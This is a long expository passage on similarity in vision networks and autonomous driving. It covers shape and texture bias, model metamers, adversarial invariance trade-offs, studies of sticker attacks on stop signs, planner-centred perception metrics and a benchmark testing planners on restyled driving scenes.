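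Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that when ImageNet-trained CNNs could give any label, they recognized the shape in only 4 percent of the combined images and the texture in 21 percent. The usual bias score does not reflect these failures because it is a ratio. A network that recognizes 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80 and 20 percent. With cleaner images of each cue, ResNet-50 relied about equally on shape and texture, while two families of newer models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, relied more on shape.

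The question isn't entirely settled. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still found that standard vision encoders mostly followed texture, and that language guidance during training moved them towards shape. But it measured this using images whose shapes and textures conflicted, so some of the same objections may apply. The preferred cue also varies with the subject matter. Burgert and colleagues found that the same architecture relied more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite photographs, and more on colour when trained on medical images.

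Safety depends less on whether a network prefers texture or shape than on whether either cue predicts the consequences. A preference for shape should help a car recognize a road under snow, but it would not help with the wall printed with a picture of a road, because the picture reproduces the road's shapes as faithfully as its textures.

### What the training objective rewards

An encoder can be trained by reconstruction. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the encoder's representation, and training reduces the mean squared error between the original and the rebuilt image, which weights every pixel equally. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall covers about 0.05 percent of the area. If the sky covers a third of the frame, an error in its colour adds nearly 700 times as much to the total error as an equally large error per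 pixel on the pedestrian. An encoder with limited space will therefore tend to record the clouds before the pedestrian. One with enough space may record both, but the training objective still doesn't treat the pedestrian as more important.

A 2026 comparison by Mahner and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. It covered 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks. The network trained to remove noise from images, which requires producing the right pixels, shared the fewest dimensions with other models. The network trained to classify objects shared the most, and classification requires ignoring many pixel differences.

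Contrastive training starts from pairs instead. The usual method makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping, blurring or recolouring it. Training then moves the representations of the two copies together and pushes those of other images away. A common form of the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(x, x^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x, x^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(x, x_j)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two representations, $x$ and $x^+$ are the copies of one image, the $x_j$ are other images, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly the closest competitors count. The loss is low when the two copies are much more similar to each other than to anything else.

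The designer's choice of alterations determines which differences the encoder learns to ignore. If the altered copies of an image differ in brightness, the encoder learns to place the same street at noon and at dusk close together, which helps a driving agent. If the copies also differ strongly in hue, training can move red and green traffic lights closer together too. The loss does not distinguish between these cases because it includes no information about what happens when the car drives on.

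Experiments confirm that these alterations matter. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) traced texture bias mainly to training objectives and image alterations, and less to architecture. Kim and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training, and found that contrastive methods with alterations such as blurring increased the preference for shape. Blurring removes fine texture, so an encoder that must match a sharp copy with a blurred one has to rely on the coarser features that remain.

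CLIP instead learns from images paired with their captions. It learns to group images that similar captions would fit, which may explain why it uses visual cues so similarly to people. Captions record what people find worth mentioning, and few people would mention that the road in a photograph is a print on a wall unless that was the point of the photograph.

### Easy features take up more room

An encoder can also represent two features unequally when the objective values them equally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed this in a setting where they controlled everything. They trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones, and it had to report two features of each list through separate outputs:

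$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The easy feature is the value of one input. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing any one of the four flips the feature's value, so no single input determines it. The two features were statistically independent, and the objective treated them alike.

The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, but it eventually reported both perfectly on new lists. To see how strongly it represented each feature, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the variance in its last hidden layer they could predict from that feature alone. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures as over 50 percent for the easy feature and about 5 percent for the hard one. A plot of the two directions with the most variance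 showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no visible effect of the hard feature.

The order of learning accounts for part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest arises because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways, using various intermediate steps that spread the relevant variance over many directions. The gap disappeared only when the network learned the hard feature first and the analysis counted every pattern of the four inputs. Similar biases appeared in other architectures and with language and image tasks, although some combinations of architecture, task and training method weakened or reversed them.

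In this experiment the network still learned the hard feature because the task required it, but a network that can do its task using an easier cue may not learn the harder one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, found that an easy feature that predicts the answer only weakly can sometimes suppress a harder one that predicts it better. For a driving network, the colour and layout of a road scene may be easy to extract, but telling whether the scene has depth may require comparing several frames. If the two cues nearly always agree in training, the network might learn little about depth.

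### Images that match only for the network

Networks and people differ even in which images they treat as similar in surface appearance, so it is too simple to say that networks group images by appearance and people group them by meaning. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched for pairs of images that a network represents almost identically. They called these model metamers, after colours that look the same to people despite containing different wavelengths of light.

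To make a metamer, they chose a natural image $x_0$ and one layer of a network, and started from an image $x$ of random noise. They then adjusted the pixels of $x$ step by step to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_0) \rVert}{\lVert \phi(x_0) \rVert}$$

where $\phi$ is the output of the chosen layer. The network itself stayed fixed. Nothing in the procedure required the new image to look like the old one, so the two could differ in any way that did not affect that layer. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its match was far better than that of random pairs of images and the network put both images in the same class.

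People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could usually recognize those made from early layers, but their accuracy fell close to chance (about 6 percent) for the last layers of all ten vision networks. Many of these images looked like coloured noise. An image could produce the same internal response in a network as a photograph of a bear, and be classified as a bear, yet look nothing like a bear to a person. The same happened with networks trained without labels, and with two networks that recognized spoken words.

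One network's metamers were usually unrecognizable to other networks too, so some of the differences a network discards are specific to that network. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognize, though they were still much harder to recognize than natural images. Feather told MIT News in 2023 that "we don't really know why it has that effect".

Metamers show that human judgment is an unreliable guide to which inputs a network will treat as alike. They do not show that a network would confuse two real streets, because a driving car will hardly ever encounter an image of coloured noise. Still, a tester who checks only pairs of scenes that people find similar will miss pairs that only the network treats as alike. Researchers therefore need to specify whose perception they mean when they call two inputs perceptually similar.

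### Does distance show what a network uses?

Much of this evidence rests on distances inside networks, but a network's later layers need not rely on the largest distances. For example, a driving network's representation might contain two numbers, with weather setting the first to +3 or −3 and the colour of a traffic light setting the second to +1 or −1. If all four combinations are equally common, the variances are 9 and 1, roughly the ratio in the experiment with easy and hard features. Two scenes that differ only in weather are 6 apart, and two that differ only in the light are 2 apart, so a cluster analysis would group the scenes by weather. The next layer can still use the second number and ignore the first, which would let the car stop at every red light.

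Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a standard way to compare two networks, or a network and a brain. It measures the similarity of every pair of stimuli in each system, then correlates the two lists. Lampinen and colleagues applied it to networks that had learned easy features, hard features or both. A network that computed both looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks that had learned the same hard task did not look particularly similar even to each other. These results are a serious objection to RSA, because two systems can score high only because they share their easiest features, and can score low even when they compute the same thing.

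The odd-one-out results are open to the same doubt. VGG-16's 70 dimensions captured 84 percent of the variance in its similarities. A feature that decides the network's answer could lie in the remaining 16 percent, since the hard feature in the controlled experiment explained only about 5 percent of the variance. CLIP shows a similar discrepancy. Its dimensions were more visual than people's, but it responded more like people than the other networks did when Burgert and colleagues removed visual cues.

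A different measure of distance would not solve the problem by itself. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks concept by concept, which shows where they agree in a way that a single score does not, but a method still has to find a feature before it can compare it. Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with encrypted data, as an extreme case. Such a system can use a feature at every step even though its internal states are designed to reveal nothing about that feature. Ordinary networks don't hide information nearly this well, but the example shows that information can be useful to a system without being easy to find.

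The objection does not apply to metamers, because no later layer can separate images that an earlier one has merged. Distances can also affect what a network learns next. Suppose engineers keep the two-number encoder and train a new policy on a few drives in which every red light occurred in rain. Weather and the light predict braking equally well in those drives, but weather produces the larger signal, so a policy trained by gradient descent will tend to rely on it more. Lampinen and colleagues likewise note that biases in a representation can bias later learning.

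Behavioural tests can show which features a trained network uses. A tester could show the car every combination of weather and light colour and record when it brakes. If it brakes for red in all weathers, the large distances between sunny and rainy scenes did no harm in that test. A causal test changes the representation directly. In the two-number example, a researcher could replace the second number for a green-light scene with its value for a red-light scene and check whether the car brakes.

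Causal tests can also miss features, because researchers usually intervene on those they have already found, often with methods that favour high-variance features. A strong intervention can override other mechanisms that produce the same behaviour, making one of several look like the only one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend combining causal tests with a much fuller description of behaviour across many systematically varied situations.

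## Adversarial inputs as errors of similarity

Researchers find adversarial inputs by searching for inputs that a network wrongly separates (over-sensitivity) or wrongly merges (over-invariance). Because they control how far each input may change, they can show how a remedy for over-sensitivity can produce over-invariance.

### Two errors within one distance

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) covers two kinds of error, both involving an image $x$ that a classifier $f$ labels correctly and a changed version $x^*$ within a fixed distance of it, $d(x, x^*) \le \epsilon$. In a sensitivity example, the classifier's answer changes, but the true label is assumed to stay the same because the change is so small. In an invariance example, the true label changes and people can still tell which class the image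 belongs to, but the classifier gives the same answer as before.

Without the limit on distance, invariance examples would be trivial to find. Any 8 that the classifier labels as a 3 would count as a changed version of a 3 that it labels correctly.

Suppose we measure the distance between two images by counting the pixels that differ. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 from the standard MNIST collection that becomes a 5 when 20 of its 784 pixels change. Suppose also that shifting the original 3 slightly to one side changes 60 pixels, though everyone still reads it as a 3. If we train a classifier to give the same answer for every image within 15 pixels of the original, it may misread the shifted 3, which the training does not cover. Extending the limit to 60 pixels would cover the shifted 3, but it would also require the classifier to read the 5 as a 3.

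The training objective shows where this requirement comes from. Adversarial training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{d(x,\,x^*) \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x^*), y\big) \right]$$

where $L$ is the loss and $y$ is the label of the original image. The inner search looks for the most damaging $x^*$ but always scores it against $y$, even if $x^*$ now shows something else. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds the distance to the nearest image of another class, the objective rewards a wrong answer there.

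A network that stays constant across a true class boundary must be over-invariant. A network trained with a smaller $\epsilon$ only might be over-sensitive, since the training objective doesn't guarantee that it will recognize the shifted 3 as a 3, but it could still learn this from other examples.

A single limit can prevent both errors only if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Pixel distance does not meet this condition. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph in which a pineapple has replaced a goldfinch, and the change is no larger, in straight-line pixel distance, than random noise that barely changes how the picture looks.

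### When people change their minds and classifiers don't

To test the argument, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits so that people might read them differently. A program altered 100 digits under each kind of limit, and one of the researchers altered others by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the people who saw it agreed on a new label.

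When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), 37 percent of the program's alterations and 88 percent of the handmade ones succeeded. A limit of 0.4 is high, because at 0.5 anyone could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

The table shows how often three classifiers agreed with people on automatically altered digits that people had relabelled.

| Classifier | Few pixels changed (%) | Each pixel changed by up to 0.3 (%) | Each pixel changed by up to 0.4 (%) |
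|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Adversarially trained with a limit of 0.3 | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| Binary-ABS, another robust design | 47 | 0 | 8 |

The samples are small, but the undefended classifier agreed with people most often in every column. Tramèr and colleagues also trained classifiers with a range of limits, and agreement with people fell as the limit rose. A classifier trained at 0.2 was over-invariant even beyond that limit, doing worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

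One of the classifiers came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87 percent of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move it from the correct answer. On the program's 100 altered digits, it gave the original label 96 percent of the time but matched people's labels only 63 percent of the time. On the handmade digits, it matched people's labels 12 percent of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same, even though the original label is wrong for many of these altered images.

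Ordinary tests miss this error because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the test set may contain nothing like the altered images. A crude cue such as the number of bright pixels can help identify an 8 in this dataset and remain useful after large pixel changes, although it has little to do with being an 8. Adversarial training can favour such a cue because it is stable. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made the classifiers agree with people more often, but those trained with large limits on pixel changes still did worse than an undefended one.

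Jacobsen and colleagues had earlier produced over-invariance with no limit on how much the image could change. They built an invertible network, which discards no information until its last step and can be run backwards from its output to an image. Some of its output numbers are class scores, and the classifier does not use the rest. They combined the class scores of one image with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first image for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

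Poor accuracy does not explain this result, since the network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5 percent, close to the 28.7 percent of VGG-19, a conventional network. A similar search on ResNet-152, which is not invertible, found pictures that matched almost as well. Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to choose the right label but not for using the rest.

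Adversarial training does not make every layer more invariant. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which robust networks rarely gave nearly identical class scores to images of different classes. This is consistent with such networks producing more recognizable metamers. A network can therefore give two images different scores and still assign them to the same class.

### Robust training since then

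Later work has improved robustness to small pixel changes, but robust models still classify unaltered images less accurately than ordinary models do. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 75.3 percent of images under attack and 93.6 percent of unaltered images, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5 percent on unaltered images.

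On ImageNet, the 30 robust models were on average 17.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model on unaltered photographs. Part of that gap comes from the ordinary model's better architecture. Compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether larger models and more data could close the gap on CIFAR-10. They trained many networks of different sizes and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90 percent accuracy under attack, even with unlimited computing power.

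They then examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which attacks had fooled their best model. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the altered versions. By their criteria, 727 no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39 percent of those, the network and most of the people chose the same new class. If people labelled the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy across all 10,000 would be 90.5 percent.

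Perturbations within the standard limit of 8/255 therefore change the true class or erase the object in about 7 percent of the test images. To score perfectly on the benchmark, a model would have to give the original label to images that plainly show something else. Three raters from the same team are weak evidence, but the scaling curves, which use no human labels, level off at almost the same figure.

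Robustness near ordinary images is also weak evidence of where a network draws its boundaries elsewhere. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the classifiers' answers, with ten judging each picture.

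The four classifiers in these contests agreed with individual people 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86 percent of the time. The average for the four had to be 50 percent, because exactly one of the two competing classifiers matched the person on each trial. The experiment does show that none of the four consistently agreed with people. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. More robust models were not noticeably closer to human judgment.

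### Replacing pixels with a learned distance

If pixel distance is a poor guide to what an image shows, a better distance might allow better training. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) propose perceptual adversarial training, which keeps the objective above but replaces $d$ with LPIPS, without the channel weights fitted to human judgments. The inner search may now shift, recolour or compress the image, as long as the altered image's features stay within $\epsilon$ of the original's. These features can come from the network being trained or from a separate one.

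Laidlaw and colleagues tested perceptual adversarial training on 100 ImageNet classes with five kinds of attack. Two limited the change in pixel values in different ways, and the other three distorted the image's geometry, colours or JPEG compression. An image counted towards the score only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all five attacks. Perceptual adversarial training scored 32.5 percent without having trained on any of them. Ordinary adversarial training scored 12.3 percent when it limited straight-line pixel distance and 0.5 percent when it limited the largest change to any pixel.

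The method generalizes better across kinds of attack, but the trade-off applies to learned distances too. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, we could classify every image perfectly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. A learned distance can be much better than pixel distance, but its errors about which images belong together carry over into training.

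When a distant traffic light turns from red to green, the LPIPS distance between the two images is small. If $\epsilon$ is large enough to include that change, training pushes the network to respond to both colours the same way. An $\epsilon$ small enough to exclude it would also exclude rain and dusk, which alter the whole image but not the meaning of the light.

Laidlaw and colleagues aim to cover only changes that people cannot see. They note that an adversarial patch, such as a printed sticker, can be obvious to people without changing what the image shows, so it falls outside their definition. Such visible changes are the practical concern on the road.

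### Stickers on stop signs

A car that stops at a clean stop sign but drives past one with stickers on it is over-sensitive, because both signs require the same action. If we compare the altered sign with an empty roadside instead, the car is over-invariant, because it drives on in both cases though only the sign requires it to stop. Jacobsen and colleagues similarly point out that an image a classifier misreads can count as either error, depending on the image we compare it with.

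In 2018, researchers put printed stickers on real stop signs in an attack called RP2. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reported that the attack succeeded 63.5 percent of the time against the detector it was designed for and 18.9 percent against others. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving.

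In a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether such results hold for commercial cars in general. They drove four recent models from popular US brands past stop signs and 25 mph signs in an empty rooftop car park. They reproduced three published attacks, each designed on two publicly available detectors, for a total of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. Every car recognized the unaltered signs in every run.

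In 28 of the 30 combinations, the altered sign had no effect in any of three runs. In the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car, it worked every time. The success rate was 6.67 percent, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6 percent for attacks transferred to unfamiliar systems. The tests took place at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, so they don't show what happens at normal speeds or in poor light.

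One possible reason is that a car can keep a sign in memory after the sign is out of view. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If the attack succeeds with probability 0.9 at each of ten independent moments, it succeeds at all ten with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35.

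The memory that protects the car from missing real signs also makes it more likely to act on false ones. If the car wrongly sees a sign with probability 0.1 at each of the ten moments, the chance that it does so at least once is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.65.

Sign memory can't explain all the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the stickers fooled had it. The cars' detectors may differ too much from the public ones used to design the attacks.

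### From a missed detection to a missed stop

A car may still stop even when its detector misses a sign. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested this with five published combinations of attack and detector. The researchers filmed printed stop signs from 4 to 45 metres away and measured how often each detector missed them. They then used those rates to simulate a car with a complete driving system, including a tracker that keeps a record of an object for a while after it was last detected.

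The attacks fooled the detectors about 45 percent of the time on average, but the simulated car never drove past the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph. Most misses occurred when the sign was still far away. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. In one case, the detector still found the altered sign 90 percent of the time at 15 to 20 metres, which left the car enough room to stop even if the detector had missed the sign at 40 metres.

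Attacks on detectors can still cause harm. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking and tracking, the rate of stop-line violations rose by about 70 percentage points. Even one of the original attacks caused violations in an average of 18 percent of runs when the researchers varied the tracker and braking strength. With printed T-shirts that hid pedestrians from the detector, the original attack led to collisions in about 47 percent of runs, and the redesigned one in 82 percent. The finding of no violations therefore holds for stop signs under one set of assumptions about the car.

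An end-to-end planner may have no separate sign detector, so testers have to look at the path it plans. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four such planners on recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark. On one drive, a printed patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four by the paper's measure. However, a patch of random texture also scored 100 percent against one planner without changing its collision rate, so a high score does not always indicate danger.

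Across many drives, the patches lowered one planner's driving score by at most 3.3 percent. *Off the Rails* attributes this to the difficulty of designing one patch that works in every scene, because direct changes to the digital images still badly impaired the same planner's driving. The average loss can also be small even when a few drives end in a crash.

Researchers have begun to ask the same questions about vision-language models, which combine images with text and can explain their driving decisions in words. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether patches that fool one such model also fool another. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) runs closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, including one scenario where the car must detect a pedestrian at a crossing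 and another where it must steer on a motorway. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change the images it receives next, so an early error can grow or the car can recover from it.

### Weighing errors by the planned path

Ordinary detection scores count a missed car far behind the vehicle much like a missed car directly ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, weigh each error by its effect on a planner instead. They trained a network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will go, given a map and the objects around it. To score a detector, they run this planner once with the true objects $o^*$ and once with the detected objects $\hat{o}$, then compare its predictions:

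$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big( p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*) \,\big\|\, p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \hat{o}) \big)$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position a time $\Delta$ from now, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A perfect detector has a planning KL-divergence (PKL) of zero.

Suppose the planner chooses only between driving on and stopping, and assigns a probability of 0.9 to driving on when it is given the true objects. If the detector reports a truck ahead that isn't there and this probability falls to 0.1, the divergence is about 1.76. If the detector misses a parked car behind and the probability falls to 0.88, the divergence is about 0.002. A score that counted errors would treat the two mistakes as equal.

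Philion and colleagues asked people which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous, using cases that PKL and a standard detection score ranked differently. People's answers matched PKL's ranking in 79 percent of 730 responses. Some participants' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

PKL measures how much the plan changes, which does not always match how much harm results. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) gives the example of an imaginary traffic cone that sends a car on a long detour. This changes the plan a great deal but does less harm than a slight change of course that makes the car hit a real cone. If the car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, a perception error may even switch the side it chooses without doing any harm.

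Their metric, called TIP, applies to planners that choose the action with the highest expected utility, a number that combines goals such as safety, comfort and progress. Let $U_{\text{true}}(a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ given the true scene, and $U_{\text{seen}}(a)$ its expected utility given the perceived one. If $a^*$ is the best action in the true scene, the effect of a perception error on the choice between $a^*$ and $a$ is

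$$\Delta(a) = \big[U_{\text{seen}}(a^*) - U_{\text{seen}}(a)\big] - \big[U_{\text{true}}(a^*) - U_{\text{true}}(a)\big]$$

TIP is the lowest value of $\Delta(a)$ over the actions the planner considers. It is zero if the error does not weaken the case for the best action, and negative if it does.

In one of Li and Yang's examples, a cone stands 2 to 3 metres to the left of the car's centre line, clear of its path. Driving on has a utility of 0, or −10 if the car would hit the cone, and braking hard has a utility of −5, so driving on is better by 5. If the car detects the cone 2 metres too far right, in its path, driving on appears worse by 5, and $\Delta$ is −10. If it detects the cone 5 metres too far right, clear of its path on the other side, driving on still appears better by 5, and $\Delta$ is 0, even though the position error is more than twice as large.

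Li and Yang split any perception error into a planning-critical part, which changes the comparison between two actions, and a planning-invariant part, which does not. By their measure, a third of the error in the first version of the cone example is planning-critical. The split gives a usable form of consequence similarity, in which two perceived scenes are equivalent for the planner if they differ only in planning-invariant ways.

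The two planner-centred metrics, PKL and TIP, can disagree about which missed obstacle is worst. In a test with a car travelling at 14 metres per second and braking gently, PKL rated a missed obstacle as worse the closer it was. TIP rated missing an obstacle at 30 metres as worse than missing one at 20, because the car had barely enough room to stop for the farther obstacle but would have hit the nearer one even if it had detected it. TIP's ranking is debatable, since braking before an unavoidable crash still reduces the speed of impact. When ten drivers judged pairs of scenes on which the metrics disagreed, their judgments matched TIP's rather than PKL's 61 percent of the time.

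Planner-centred metrics can also change how engineers choose a detector. Li and Yang trained a detector for 15 passes through its data. A standard detection score tended to keep rising, but PKL and TIP hardly improved after the seventh pass. The later training reduced errors that had little effect on this planner's decisions.

Both metrics depend on the planner they use, so if the planner ignores something that matters, the metric will treat errors about it as harmless. Philion and colleagues describe a scene in which their detector reported several people who were not there, but PKL scarcely penalized these errors because the car was waiting at a light. They add that an autonomous taxi looking for its passenger would need to detect people on the pavement accurately. Li and Yang warn that scores from different planners are not comparable and that engineers should test a planner thoroughly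 before relying on it.

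## Driving when weather, light or image style changes

A planner that leaves its lane because of rain or dusk is over-sensitive to an appearance shift. This error is hard to isolate in ordinary recordings because rainy drives often come from different streets than dry ones. If a planner does worse on the rainy drives, either the rain or the streets could be the cause.

### The same road in ten styles

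Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, separated the two causes by redrawing real photographs. They treat a driving scene as a combination of appearance $A$ and geometry $G$, the layout of the road and the objects on it:

$$P(A, G) = P(A \mid G)\,P(G)$$

Their benchmark, navdream, varies $P(A \mid G)$ and holds $P(G)$ fixed. They took 2,304 scenes from NAVSIM's recorded drives and redrew each one in ten styles with the image generator Flux. Some styles imitate weather or light, such as heavy snow, dust or sunset. Others imitate camera faults, a faded photograph or the toy-like graphics of the CARLA simulator. With three camera views per scene, this produced 69,120 images.

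The tests covered three planners that choose a path in different ways. LTF calculates one path directly. DiffusionDrive starts from noisy versions of typical paths and refines them in steps. GTRS-Dense scores a long list of candidate paths and picks the best. Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of each:

- The standard version has an encoder trained for driving on ordinary NAVSIM images.
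- The "extra styles" version also trained on five of the ten styles, using 40 percent of the scenes.
- The DINOv3 version replaces the encoder with DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder that learned from photographs without labels. Its weights stay frozen, so training on driving changes only a small adapter and the planning layers. This version never trained on redrawn images.

All the versions then faced the other five styles, in the remaining 60 percent of the scenes.

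### How the driving score works

For each scene, the planner receives the images from one moment and plans the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that path, and the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS) rates the result. With the weights that Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, the formula is

$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

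The four factors in front are penalties for at-fault collisions ($NC$), leaving the drivable area ($DAC$), driving in the wrong direction ($DDC$) and ignoring traffic lights ($TLC$). The fraction is a weighted average of time to collision ($TTC$), progress along the route ($EP$), lane keeping ($LK$) and two measures of comfort ($HC$ and $EC$). As *MORE* (2026) explains, $TTC$ checks whether the car would stay clear of a collision if it kept its speed and heading, and $EP$ compares its progress with an estimate of the most it could safely make. A violation doesn't count if the human driver committed the same one in that scene.

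Suppose a plan breaks no rules and earns full marks except for 0.8 on progress and 0.5 on $EC$. Its score is (5 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 1) / 16 = 0.875, or 87.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. If the plan instead took the car off the drivable area, its score would be zero.

The table shows average scores on the original images and in the new styles. The loss, in brackets, is the drop as a percentage of the original score. For the standard LTF, it is (84.5 − 76.0) / 84.5, or 10.1 percent.

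| Planner | Standard | Extra styles in training | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 (10.1%) | 85.2 → 81.9 (3.8%) | 85.7 → 84.8 (1.0%) |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 (7.9%) | 86.6 → 82.0 (5.3%) | 87.3 → 86.7 (0.7%) |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 (5.8%) | 87.9 → 85.2 (3.1%) | 87.8 → 87.2 (0.7%) |

The planners lost points in different ways. The standard LTF's score for staying in the drivable area fell from 92.4 to 87.5, and its collision score fell from 97.8 to 94.7. These are penalties that can reduce a scene's score to zero, so they probably account for most of LTF's loss. GTRS-Dense mostly stayed on the road, but its progress score fell from 81.8 to 75.9, and in one redrawn scene it planned hardly any movement.

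A small loss is good only if the original score was high. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) lists a planner that receives the car's own speed and similar data but no images, and it scored 65.6 on an earlier version of NAVSIM's metric. Its loss on navdream would be zero because it can't respond to appearance. The DINOv3 planners don't have this problem, because they match or nearly match the standard planners on the original images.

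### Freezing or fine-tuning the encoder

Freezing the encoder may not explain these improvements, because the DINOv3 network was also much larger than the encoders it replaced and was trained on far more images. To test the effect of freezing, Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and keeps the rest the same. They built LTF on a smaller DINOv3 network and trained it twice, once with the encoder frozen and once with fine-tuning, in which training on driving also updates the encoder.

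| Encoder | NAVSIM's full test set | Original images in navdream | New styles | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 86.8 | 86.4 | 79.9 | 7.5% |
| Frozen | 86.4 | 86.4 | 84.5 | 2.2% |

A developer who relied on ordinary tests would choose the fine-tuned encoder or see no difference. But in the new styles, the fine-tuned encoder's loss was more than three times that of the frozen one. It was closer to the standard LTF's 10.1 percent than to the frozen version's loss, so most of the benefit of starting from DINOv3 had disappeared. The experiment covers one planner, and the 0.4-point advantage on the full test set may be noise, but the 4.6-point gap in the new styles is less likely to be.

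Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets the encoder specialize in textures and other quirks of the training images. This is plausible because such cues can serve as shortcuts for predicting the human driver's path. The frozen encoder probably does better because networks in the DINO family learn by matching altered copies of the same photograph, much as in contrastive training, and so learn to ignore many changes of light and colour.

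The ablation is evidence against simply preferring features trained on the task. It is weaker evidence about encoders trained on consequences, which a later section covers, because LTF learns mainly by copying recorded human paths. The frozen version also still needed training on driving. Its adapter and planning layers learned which of DINOv3's features to use, and with a simpler adapter the score on NAVSIM's full test set fell from 86.6 to 81.4.

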